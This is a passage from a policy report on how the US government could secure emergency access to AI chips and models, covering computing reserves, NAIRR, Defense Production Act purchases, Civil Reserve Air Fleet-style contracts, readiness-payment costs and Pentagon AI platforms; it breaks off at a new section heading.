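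The blueprint's most useful idea is a way to pay for spare capacity without leaving chips idle. When an agency buys a new system, the reserve would pay for extra capacity. The council puts this at 20 per cent, based on similar arrangements at federal agencies. Scientists would use the extra capacity in normal times, and in return the operator would commit a much larger share of the whole system to emergencies.

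Suppose an agency plans a machine with 10,000 chips and the reserve pays for 2,000 more. Outside emergencies, scientists use all 12,000. In an emergency, the operator gives up 6,000 and scientists keep the other 6,000. Without the extra chips, they would keep only 4,000. The scheme reduces the disruption to science, though it cannot prevent it, and gives operators a reason to join.

The council estimated $2 million a year for the programme office and another $2 million a year for software to link the members' machines. The additional hardware would cost far more. For example, NSF is building a large computing facility in Texas at a total project cost of $457 million, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*. A 20 per cent addition at that price would cost about $91 million, more than the office and software combined would cost over 20 years.

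Only seven organisations and individuals responded when the White House asked for comments on the idea. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, argued that members should not be able to opt out when their resources matched a need. This would make the reserve dependable but might discourage companies from joining. The company also warned that a crisis could disrupt the reserve's own machines. A wave of attacks on infrastructure might do this by cutting the power to a computing centre or breaking into it.

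The council wanted the reserve to support sensitive work, but it also expected users to plan for releasing their data and code to the public. That condition suits a virus simulation, but in a cyber emergency officials would need a separate track with restricted access and no duty to publish. The blueprint leaves the details of such arrangements for later.

### An office but no reserve

The reserve has advanced slowly since 2021. In July 2022 its next steps were tabletop exercises, workshops and further study of matters such as governance and triggers, according to *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)*, a set of slides by Parashar (2022), an NSF official who had helped to found the COVID-19 consortium. The first tabletop exercise took place two years later, on 21 August 2024. Cohen and Patel (2024) recorded the results in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After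 Action Report* for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government.

IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) summarises an exercise in which twenty experts worked through two imagined disasters, a large leak of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the north-western United States. It reports that the reserve could fill many roles but still had no settled focus or scope. The exercise also indicated that agencies lacked the legal authority to cooperate properly and should have it in place before a crisis. More than four years earlier, the consortium had managed with a statement of intent, which worked for open research by volunteers but would not let one agency spend its money or share its restricted data on another's behalf.

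The reserve now has a Pilot Program Office under NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks. NITRD describes the office as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to rapid access and lists only two activities, the exercise report and a workshop in March 2025. There is no public sign of an appropriation, a signed agreement with a provider or a machine with an emergency commitment. The listed member agencies include the Defense and Energy departments, the National Institutes of Health and NSF. The list omits FEMA, which the consortium's organisers had said they should have involved sooner, and CISA, which would probably lead the response to a wave of cyberattacks on utilities.

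### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) focuses more on AI than the reserve does and, unlike the reserve, is in daily use. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give academic researchers computing, data and AI models they could not otherwise afford. Its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners and over 800 research projects since the launch.

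The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent. On 1 September 2026 the agency announced an operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, in partnership with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years. The centre will coordinate computing providers, run a single national portal, and train and support users. Both supercomputer centres took part in the COVID-19 consortium, so some of the people and institutions that would matter in another emergency are already in place.

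The $35 million award covers operations, management and coordination but excludes infrastructure purchases such as chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids. NAIRR therefore depends on what federal agencies and companies contribute from their own budgets. This fits the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a "lean and sustainable" operation, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

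NAIRR allocates its resources monthly, separately from NSF's grant competitions, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on a commercial blog. This is quick by academic standards, but in an emergency a research team that had just missed a round might wait several weeks. The COVID-19 consortium got its first project running two days after the first proposal arrived. NAIRR would need a way to review urgent requests outside the monthly cycle.

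NSF's list of duties for the new centre includes nothing about emergencies, so NAIRR does not appear to have a rule for redirecting its capacity in a crisis. This may matter little for publicly funded machines, since NSF opened its supercomputers to COVID-19 research in 2020 by sending researchers a letter and could presumably do something similar again. The companies' contributions are less certain, because a firm that donates cloud credits for university research has not necessarily agreed to supply CISA during a cyberattack, and it may have promised the same chips to paying customers.

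An emergency rule would still need few extra resources, because NAIRR's centre will already have the portal, support staff and contacts with providers that a new office would have created under the 2021 blueprint. NSF could ask each provider to state in advance how much it would release in a declared emergency, how quickly, and for what kinds of work. These arrangements would take time, so NSF would have to make them before a crisis. NSF published its call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), on 2 September 2025, and the award came almost exactly a year later.

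### The Genesis Mission and Britain's AI Research Resource

The Genesis Mission is a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and the Department of Energy's laboratories are central to it. The main difference from NAIRR is that the department controls its own systems and can set priorities for them, whereas NAIRR brokers access to machines that many organisations own. The department also has staff who are used to handling classified work.

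The department is also acquiring much larger machines. ExecutiveGov describes Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, as the largest AI supercomputer in the department's network, and expects its companion, Equinox, to have 10,000. The Department of Energy (2025) also announced Lux, an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and credited its unusually fast schedule to a new form of partnership with industry. Two machines at Los Alamos should follow in 2027 and 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026).

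Partnerships like these could determine how useful the machines are in an emergency. If a company helps pay for a public supercomputer in return for a share of its time, the government may have to negotiate before using that share. Officials could avoid this by writing the emergency terms into the original agreement, while the company still needs their consent to get its share.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers access to a small group of public machines. The best known, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. With so few systems, the British government would have fewer owners to persuade than NSF. It would also have less spare capacity, and any large emergency job would displace a larger share of the country's other AI research.

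### How the public share compares with private computing

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If each modern AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, Solstice would draw around 200 megawatts at its full size and Equinox around 20. That would make Solstice, the Energy Department's biggest AI machine, about a fifth the size of Colossus 2, and Equinox about a fiftieth.

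A fifth of the largest private site is a respectable amount of computing, but the comparison overstates the public side's strength because the biggest companies operate several large sites and the government would be diverting its best machine from other national work. The consortium's 2020 total of 600 petaflops is not comparable with figures for AI chips, because supercomputing centres usually quote their speed for high-precision arithmetic, while AI models run on much less precise numbers.

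Public machines are well suited to scientific work in an emergency, such as screening drugs against a new virus, predicting the path of a gas leak or modelling a flood. Researchers already run such work on them, often with software they have used for years. Some of it might run faster on them than on commercial AI systems, because supercomputers have the high-precision arithmetic and fast connections between processors that simulations need.

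They could also run AI models for a fairly large response. Suppose CISA wants a separate copy of a strong model for each of 500 water plants under attack, and each copy needs 16 chips. Equinox alone could supply the 8,000 chips required, and twice that number would take up only 16 per cent of Solstice. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that chips would not be the main obstacle in an emergency of this size.

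Getting the right model would be harder. Officials could immediately install an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Action Plan notes that such models suit organisations with sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company. A utility's network logs are one example. But the strongest models generally belong to developers that keep the weights private, so the government would need a developer's permission to use one, even if it owned all the chips it needed.

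Research computers would need some preparation even for an open-weight model. Most supercomputing centres queue jobs and sometimes close for maintenance, while someone responding to an intrusion needs an answer at any hour. Many outside researchers share these systems, so they are a poor place for a water plant's control programs. The AI Action Plan recommends secure computing environments at NSF and the Department of Energy for work with restricted federal data. If these environments had capacity for an emergency model and approval to receive utilities' data, they would remove much of the delay.

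Public computing capacity is weakest as a reserve for tasks on the scale of a whole commercial AI service. If an attack disabled a major cloud provider and every federal agency needed a replacement at once, the public machines could probably serve only the most urgent users.

### Buying a public cloud with the Defense Production Act

Some proposals would enlarge the public share. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Dodge (2024) argues that the president could begin building a government-owned cloud even if Congress never approved a dedicated programme. The government would buy GPUs under Title III of the Act, use Title I to put its orders ahead of other customers', and pay from the Act's existing fund.

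Dodge mainly wants to increase competition in a market that a few companies dominate and to support research for public purposes. A public cloud would also help in an emergency. If scientists and agencies used it every day, it would already be running under government control, and no cloud company could refuse to release it.

The legal argument is fairly strong. The Act allows purchases "for Government use", and its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which extends to computer systems. Dodge also notes that President Reagan used the Act to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics. The president would normally have to find that the chips were essential, that industry would not otherwise supply enough of them, and that buying them was the most practical solution. According to Dodge, presidents often waive these findings, along with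 the $50 million limit on purchases that Congress has not approved. Dodge assumes that Title I also requires the president to find GPUs scarce and critical, a stricter reading than the statute's wording supports.

Money is a bigger problem. Dodge estimates that the several hundred million dollars available in the fund would buy "thousands" of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the fund could buy only 25,000 even if it held its maximum of $750 million. A working data centre also needs servers, networking, buildings and power. If chips made up half the total cost, the fund would pay for 12,500 of them, an eighth of the number in Solstice. The fund is also needed for other defence shortages, so even that number is optimistic.

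The purchase could also hurt other users. Dodge acknowledges that when chips are scarce, government orders could displace important private customers in the near term. The paper quotes a warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the displaced customers could include makers of life-saving medical equipment. Buying well before a crisis would limit this harm, since the government could spread its orders over several years and would have less need for Title I.

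The case for this purchase has weakened since 2024, because the Energy Department has found other ways to obtain far larger machines. Officials might do more good by using the fund to expand those machines, if the Act allows it. At the blueprint's rate of 20 per cent, $750 million would pay for the emergency share of $3.75 billion of public computing, at sites that already have power, staff and regular users.

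## Contracts that reserve private computing capacity

A government can also reserve private AI chips by contract, without buying or seizing them. The company that owns the chips keeps selling computing time to its ordinary customers but promises to provide the government with a stated amount in an emergency. Unlike a rated order, such a contract settles the price and other terms before the emergency. It can also cover far more chips than the publicly owned systems have.

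The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended contracts like these for the military. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the plan calls for the Defense Department to lead agreements with cloud companies, other operators of computing infrastructure and other relevant firms to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The stated purpose is to prepare the department for "a significant conflict". A wave of attacks on water plants could easily be a national emergency without being a significant conflict, and the plan does not provide for CISA to share the capacity. The agreements would cover only computing, so the department would have to arrange access to models and engineers separately.

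The plan has no legal force. It only recommends its 19 or so actions for the Defense Department, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*. Officials would still have to decide how many chips to reserve, what to pay for them and which customers to displace.

### What the Pentagon has signed since

No agreement with an emergency priority clause has become public. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, promises substantial spending on computing and "creative partnerships" with companies. The strategy does not mention priority in an emergency.

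In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to put their AI on its classified networks. Some of the eight already had active contracts, but others had yet to sign formal ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). A source told the newspaper that Nvidia's deal covers its Nemotron models, not its chips. The department said the companies would provide resources to deploy their products, which probably includes some computing power, but this is much less than a promise to free thousands of chips at short notice.

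The Army has come closer to trading land for computing power. In March it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne to develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The companies will pay for and run the data centres. In exchange for the land, the Army gets access to computing power, Task & Purpose reported.

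The Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by 2027, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 50,000 chips. But an amendment to the House defence bill would bar leases for such projects unless the company agreed not to use data-centre equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An Army official said Congress should not create barriers that drive companies away, according to Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026). The leases would work as an emergency reserve only if they gave the Army a claim on chips that the developer had rented to somebody else.

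The Pentagon is also planning its own compute centres, the largest of them over 100 megawatts. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the department was meanwhile working with industry to use existing capacity. The next large cloud contract would be a natural place for a priority clause. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the department wants to open the successor to its current $9 billion arrangement to companies beyond the four biggest providers. A standard clause in that contract could create a reserve across several suppliers at once.

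The 2026 American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, gives some idea of how quickly military demand can grow. Stanley testified that the number of users rose fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank, said that daily use of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, rose by 4,425 per cent to a peak of 20 billion. DefenseScoop quoted Stanley as saying that AI agents used 894 million tokens a day. These figures are a poor guide to how many chips to reserve, because they measure different things and the think tank was arguing for the Pentagon to set up a "Strategic Compute Reserve". But even a fourfold increase would exceed the capacity of a system that had bought only enough for normal days.

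### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The closest working model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the United States created after the Berlin Airlift. Airlines pledge aircraft to the military for emergencies, and in return the military gives them access to its peacetime charter business.

The U.S. Air Force's 2014 fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* sets out the terms for airlines that join the fleet. To join the international part, an airline must pledge at least 30 per cent of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15 per cent of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four complete crews for each aircraft. It must also have a year's experience of comparable commercial flying. Military inspectors examine its aircraft, crew training and maintenance before it gets a contract, and officials review its safety record and finances every six months.

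The fleet has three stages of activation:

| Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief |
| II | A major war in one region |
| III | National mobilisation |

The head of US Transportation Command can activate any stage with the defense secretary's approval. Once an airline has a mission, it has 24 to 48 hours to get an aircraft ready, although another US Air Force fact sheet lists up to 72 hours, depending on the stage. The airline still operates and maintains its aircraft, which keep their civil status, while the military controls the missions (Aviation Today, 2021).

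The military has activated the fleet three times: for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, for the invasion of Iraq in 2002 and 2003, and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. For the evacuation, the Department of Defense (2021) called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. They flew evacuees from way stations outside Kabul to staging bases so that military aircraft could concentrate on the dangerous flights out of Kabul. Commercial airliners made more than 420 flights, according to the Federal Times (2023).

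This was a success, but not a severe test. Airlines had 450 aircraft in the fleet at the time, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It's Been Activated*, so the military called on only 4 per cent of them. Nobody has ever activated Stage III, which is meant to provide aircraft for a national mobilisation.

The fleet has also shrunk, from 553 aircraft in June 2014 to 450 in August 2021. Airlines join to get military charter business, and there is less of it when fewer troops are overseas. An airline that gives up aircraft in a crisis also risks losing passengers to a competitor that has pledged fewer. Air Mobility Command, which manages the fleet for the Air Force, has since changed its structure after a review that treated readiness as the main goal.

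The US military is adapting the airline scheme to satellites through the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. Davenport, in *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve*, argues that lessons from the airline scheme will help attract companies. The designers of the unbuilt National Strategic Computing Reserve also cited the airline scheme as a model, according to OODA Loop.

### Voluntary agreements between competitors

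Each airline can sign its own contract with the military, and a single cloud company could do the same. A reserve covering several companies would be harder to arrange, because they would have to discuss how much spare capacity they had, which customers they would displace and who would supply what. Competitors that discuss these things risk breaking antitrust law.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4558) lets competitors cooperate for national defence under government-sponsored plans called *voluntary agreements*. An official with authority from the president must first find that conditions may threaten national defence or preparations for it. A government sponsor then brings the companies together, chairs their meetings and keeps a record. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the head of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no plan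 less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

A company sued or prosecuted under antitrust law has a defence if it was following the agreement. The defence does not cover actions outside the agreement, and it fails if the company acted in order to break antitrust law. Section 708 also gives the company a defence against a displaced customer's claim for breach of contract if the breach was predominantly caused by emergency action under the agreement. The company must still do what it can to limit the customer's losses.

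During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA used section 708 to set up an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies share information under its supervision and plan together how to produce and distribute scarce goods such as protective equipment. The agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, about five months after President Trump declared a national emergency. It was still useful in a pandemic that lasted for years, but a five-month delay would be far too long in a wave of cyberattacks.

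A government could avoid the delay by sponsoring an agreement between cloud companies now under Section 708, which stays in force even if most of the Act lapses in December. But companies join by choice, so an agreement alone would not guarantee any chips. The government would also need a contract with each company for a definite amount of capacity.

### From aircraft to chips

Suppose a cloud company with 100,000 chips pledges 10,000 of them to the government for up to 30 days in an emergency. The contract first has to define the chips as carefully as the air fleet defines its aircraft. It should specify the model, its memory and how many chips must be in one building with fast links between them. The company should also promise engineers who can set up the government's work at any hour, the equivalent of the air fleet's four crews per aircraft.

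The government would need to test whether the company can deliver the capacity it promised. An official might call without warning on a Saturday night, ask for 500 chips and run a real analysis on them. The most useful measure is the time from the call to the first usable result. A company that passes only with a week's notice has given little evidence that it could deliver in an emergency.

Developers regularly save a copy of a training run, called a *checkpoint*, so they can restart after a fault. If the last checkpoint is 30 minutes old when 10,000 chips stop, the customer loses 5,000 chip-hours, worth $15,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A few minutes' warning could let the customer save a new checkpoint and lose almost nothing. The company should also stop whole jobs instead of taking a few chips from each. In a large training run, thousands of chips wait for one another at every step, so removing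 a tenth of them could stop the rest.

*Keeping data separate.* The military runs classified work only in dedicated, government-controlled facilities. Commercial data centres have looser access rules and may employ foreign nationals, as Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, explains in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (2026), an opinion article that QOSHE reposted from The Hill. Carroll proposes that the military run classified work on commercial chips in defined emergencies, with software controlling who can see the data and ensuring that nothing sensitive remains afterwards. Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government data this way.

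Carroll accepts that software controls are not foolproof, but she thinks the risk may be worth taking if it lets the military retrain a critical model in days instead of weeks. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes that officials secure and certify the data centres in peacetime, so that the slow security review is done before a crisis and the centres are ready to switch to classified work in a war.

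A less risky approach would be to divide the work as in the Afghan evacuation, when the airlines took the safer flights. Commercial chips could take over the military's unclassified work and free its secure machines for classified work. Carroll's problem would also be smaller for CISA, because a water plant's network logs are sensitive but usually unclassified.

At 2 kilowatts each, 10,000 chips need about 20 megawatts of power. If the chips are already running customers' jobs, the government's work can use the same electricity. The contract should still name a second site in case the emergency includes a power failure.

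Moving the data could take longer than freeing the chips. If 500 water plants each had 100 gigabytes of logs, sending the 50 terabytes would take about 11 hours over a link of 10 gigabits per second, or more than four and a half days over a link a tenth as fast. Officials could save much of this time by copying basic data, such as the plants' control programs, to a secure store in advance.

*Returning the chips.* The contract should set an end date and require a new decision for any extension. When the government finishes, the company should delete the government's data, check that it is gone and restart customers' jobs from their checkpoints. The government should release chips in batches as its need falls, much as the military activates the air fleet only to the extent necessary.

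### Which customers should lose their chips first

A cloud company could free most of the 10,000 chips without touching anyone's urgent work. One reasonable order is:

| Order | Work that stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap jobs whose buyers have agreed to interruptions | A delay that the discount already covers |
| 2 | The company's own experiments and training runs | Slower development of its products |
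| 3 | Customers' training runs and overnight data processing | Missed deadlines |
| 4 | Ordinary live services, such as shopping assistants | An immediate loss of service for the public |
| Never | Hospitals, utilities, emergency services and firms defending networks | Possible injury, or a worse emergency |

Cloud companies already sell cheap interruptible capacity, so the first group would need few new rules. A frontier developer would find the second group harder to interrupt, because it might fall behind rivals if it stopped training for a month. A voluntary agreement could help by spreading the interruption across several developers.

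Customers in the third and fourth groups should learn the rules when they sign up, and their contracts should state how much compensation they would get. A company that could not tolerate an interruption could then pay for protected capacity or arrange a backup. Without such rules, the cloud company would have to decide under pressure which customers to interrupt, and it might favour its largest customers over those with the most urgent needs.

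To protect hospitals and utilities from interruption, a cloud company has to know which of its computing they depend on. A hospital might use software from a small firm that rents chips from the cloud company, which would see only the small firm's name. CISA's Telecommunications Service Priority programme deals with a similar problem for telephone and data lines by letting hospitals, utilities and emergency services register important lines in advance so that carriers repair them first. A register for computing could work the same way, with officials checking the claims so that ordinary businesses could not use it to avoid interruption.

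### What a promise of capacity should cost

A *readiness payment* is money or guaranteed peacetime business that a government gives a supplier in return for a promise of capacity in an emergency. The smallest cash payment that lets the supplier break even, per chip per year, is:

F = p × d × (r + k − g) − b

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of activation in any one year | 0.1 |
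| d | Hours of government use if activation happens | 720 (30 days) |
| r | Market price of the chip per hour | $3 |
| k | Compensation to displaced customers per hour | $2 |
| g | Government's payment per hour | $3 |
| b | Yearly value of peacetime business to the supplier, per pledged chip | $0 |

All these values are invented. The formula also assumes that the supplier is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result, not how much the result varies.

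In each hour of an emergency, the supplier loses $3 of normal sales per chip and pays $2 in compensation, but receives $3 from the government. It is therefore $2 worse off per hour, or $1,440 over 720 hours. Since the chance of activation is one in ten each year, the average loss is $144 per chip a year. To cover this, the government would have to pay $1.44 million a year for 10,000 chips.

Renting the same chips all year and leaving them idle would cost about $263 million, so the promise costs roughly 0.5 per cent of that. This supports Carroll's argument against stockpiling chips in classified data centres, although a government could narrow the gap by putting its own chips to good use in peacetime. In an emergency, the government would also pay $21.6 million for its 30 days of use.

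The air fleet pays its members with peacetime business instead of cash. In the formula, this means raising b, and F falls to zero when b reaches $144. Only the profit on the business counts, so at a 10 per cent margin the supplier would need $14.4 million of government work a year for its 10,000 chips. An agency that already spent this much on cloud computing could get the reserve for little extra money by buying only from companies that made a pledge. The government could also reduce F to zero by paying $5 an hour during an emergency, enough to cover the supplier's lost sales and the compensation.

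The value of p is largely a guess. The military has activated the air fleet three times in about 70 years, or roughly 4 per cent a year. At that rate the payment would fall from $144 to about $58. Frequent cyber emergencies could push the payment well above $144.

The formula leaves out the cost of preparation. Ten engineers with security clearances, at $300,000 each, would cost $3 million a year, twice the readiness payment. A yearly 24-hour test of all 10,000 chips would add $480,000, at the same loss of $2 per chip-hour. With the readiness payment, the total would be about $4.9 million, under 2 per cent of the cost of renting the chips all year.

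The supplier also needs a reason to keep its promise. With these numbers, an activation costs it $14.4 million, as much as it receives in ten years of readiness payments. A supplier that had signed only a year earlier might prefer to return the money and refuse to provide the capacity. The contract therefore needs a penalty of more than $14.4 million, or the supplier must stand to lose enough future government business. A small company might also demand more than the break-even payment, because an activation in the contract's first year could ruin it.

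### Where the airline comparison breaks down

A crisis could increase demand for chips from other buyers as well as the government. Security firms would analyse the same attacks, utilities would look for flaws in their systems, and other governments would call on the same suppliers. The price of a chip-hour might therefore rise just as the government activated the contract. If r tripled to $9 during emergencies and nothing else changed, the break-even payment would quadruple to $576 per chip, and an activation would cost the supplier $57.6 million. A penalty based on the price in normal times would then be far too small. The government could instead link its hourly payment to the market price, but it would need a larger emergency budget.

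Several agencies might also count on the same chips. If the Pentagon, CISA and an allied government each had a claim on the same block of 10,000 chips, they would appear to have 30,000. Air Mobility Command assigns missions for the whole air fleet, and computing would need a similar office, or at least a register of pledges and a rule about whose claim comes first.

Chips are also less interchangeable than airliners. Software for Nvidia's chips may need substantial changes before it runs on Google's, and a large model may not fit on older chips with less memory. Ten thousand chips spread across many sites can process separate queries but would be poorly suited to training a single model. A pledged airliner can stay useful for decades, but the best models may need newer chips within a few years. Officials would have to update the pledge regularly and test the pledged capacity with the models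 they expected to use.

Data centres, unlike aircraft, cannot be moved away from danger. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in Operation Epic Fury, and DefenseScoop reported that drones hit three Amazon facilities. Pledging a data centre's capacity to the military could make it a more attractive target while it still serves civilian customers. Spreading the capacity across several sites would reduce the damage from any one attack but leave each site with fewer chips for large jobs.

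The formula's most serious flaw is that it counts the compensation the supplier pays but not the harm an interruption causes to customers who cannot wait. If a hospital lost a system that helped its doctors read scans, $2 per chip-hour would fall far short of covering the harm to a patient whose diagnosis came too late. Raising the readiness payment would not help that patient, because the money goes to the supplier. The contract should therefore exempt such users from displacement, even if this leaves the government with fewer chips.

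## Keeping advanced models ready for government use

Reserved chips are useful only if the government also has a model to run on them and permission to run it. In the hypothetical 114-day delay, security approval took 60 days, more than any other step. Where the model runs largely determines how much of that time an agency can save by preparing.

### Three places to run a model

An agency can use a model through a commercial API, which runs on the developer's machines, as any private customer would. It can also use a copy in a government cloud, which runs in data centres that a cloud company keeps apart for public agencies. In the most closed arrangement, the weights are on a classified network with no connection to the internet.

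| | Commercial API | Government cloud | Isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Quickest, but usually rules out sensitive data | Slower, though many agencies can rely on one review | Slowest, and covers the hardware and every file carried in |
| Updates | Immediate | Days to months later | Later still, by hand |
| Spare capacity | Largest, shared with all customers | Smaller, shared with other agencies | Only the chips already installed |
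| Who can log requests | Developer and agency | Agency, cloud company and sometimes the developer | Government |
| Who can stop the service | Developer | Developer or cloud company | Government |
| Main theft risk | A break-in at the developer | A break-in at the developer or the cloud company | An insider who copies the weights |

Before an agency uses new software, an official normally has to grant an *authority to operate*, a formal judgement that the system is secure enough for the agency's data. Civilian agencies can save work by choosing a cloud service that has passed FedRAMP, a shared federal security review. Anthropic released its Fable 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 and soon made it available to any agency that needs the "High" level of FedRAMP, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. If an approval covers the whole service in this way, adding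 a new model need not take another 60 days.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up its own reviews. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that it was testing AI agents that do part of the compliance paperwork. This could reduce the time spent writing, but an official would still have to judge the risk.

Slow updates are a weakness if attackers have newer models, but they also keep the model unchanged between updates. A developer can change or retire a model behind an API, and a prompt that worked last week may then give worse answers. Staff on an isolated network know they will have the model they practised on when an emergency comes.

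Capacity is the isolated network's biggest problem. Suppose its chips can handle 25 per cent more than normal demand. If demand rises fourfold, as use of the Pentagon's networks did during the campaign against Iran, the network can serve only about 31 per cent of it. Officials would have to decide whose requests should wait.

A developer that can see an agency's requests may notice a stolen account or an employee misusing the model, but it also sees the agency's data. On an isolated network, the government has to look for misuse itself. The developer can cancel a stolen API password, but somebody who steals the weights can keep the model and try to remove its safeguards.

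The government can also cut off a model that its own agencies need. In June it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When it began to ease those restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored Mythos 5 first to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). The administration approved more than 100 American organisations to use it (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). An emergency plan should therefore specify which official can exempt responders from such restrictions.

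A government cloud would probably suit CISA best for responding to a wave of attacks on water plants. A classified network would add a slow review for data that is mostly unclassified and shut out utility engineers without security clearances.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, is closest to the government-cloud design. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and serves military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. Its models are approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive but unclassified data.

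The platform's user numbers are impressive but hard to reconcile. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* said it had passed one million unique users by February 2026. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million *daily* users. In September, a senior official told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited another official's figure.

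The weekly and total user figures conflict, because a platform cannot have more users in a week than it has had since it opened. Officials had been quoting the 1.7 million total since early July, so it may have been out of date, or the weekly figure may count something else, such as visits. The figure of half a million regular users is the most useful for emergency planning, because these people already have accounts and know roughly what the models can do.

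Much of what they have practised is office work. Early users praised the platform for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Someone who drafts memos with Gemini every day would still have to learn to check its analysis of a pump controller's code. The Pentagon has better evidence of wartime use from Maven, a separate system that helps commanders choose targets. Stanley, the department's AI chief, said Maven had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. That shows heavy use in a planned campaign, but it doesn't show that the department could recover quickly after a supplier failed or switch suddenly to an unfamiliar task.

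The platform has also been slow to add models. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but users got it only on 31 August, together with Grok, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The addition took 203 days even though the platform was already running. Routine use of one model clearly does not make the next one ready, though officials would presumably move faster in a crisis.

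### Eight companies for the classified networks

The agreements the Pentagon announced with eight technology companies in May 2026 cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. The department did not say when the models would arrive. In July, Edwards relayed a report that the companies' products were already running at these levels, but in September a senior official quoted by Harper still described putting frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

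The department said the agreements would "prevent AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. It had reason to worry, because Anthropic was at first the only company with a model on the classified networks. But not all eight companies supply a model that could replace another's. Miami Herald's *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a reprint from the New York Times, explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are there largely to host models, while the agreements with model makers determine how the military can use the AI. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether any company has promised extra capacity or advance notice of withdrawal.

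A second supplier adds less protection if it shares points of failure with the first. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from faults in a cloud they share, both will be down together for at least 44 hours a year. A department that wants its backup to fail independently should therefore run it in another company's data centre.

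GenAI.mil could also tie users to individual products even though it offers several. BGR reported that one defence official described it as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". Every model on the platform also needs chips, and in September Stanley said of the department's computing, "We don't have the capacity", according to Harper.

### Restricted releases to defenders

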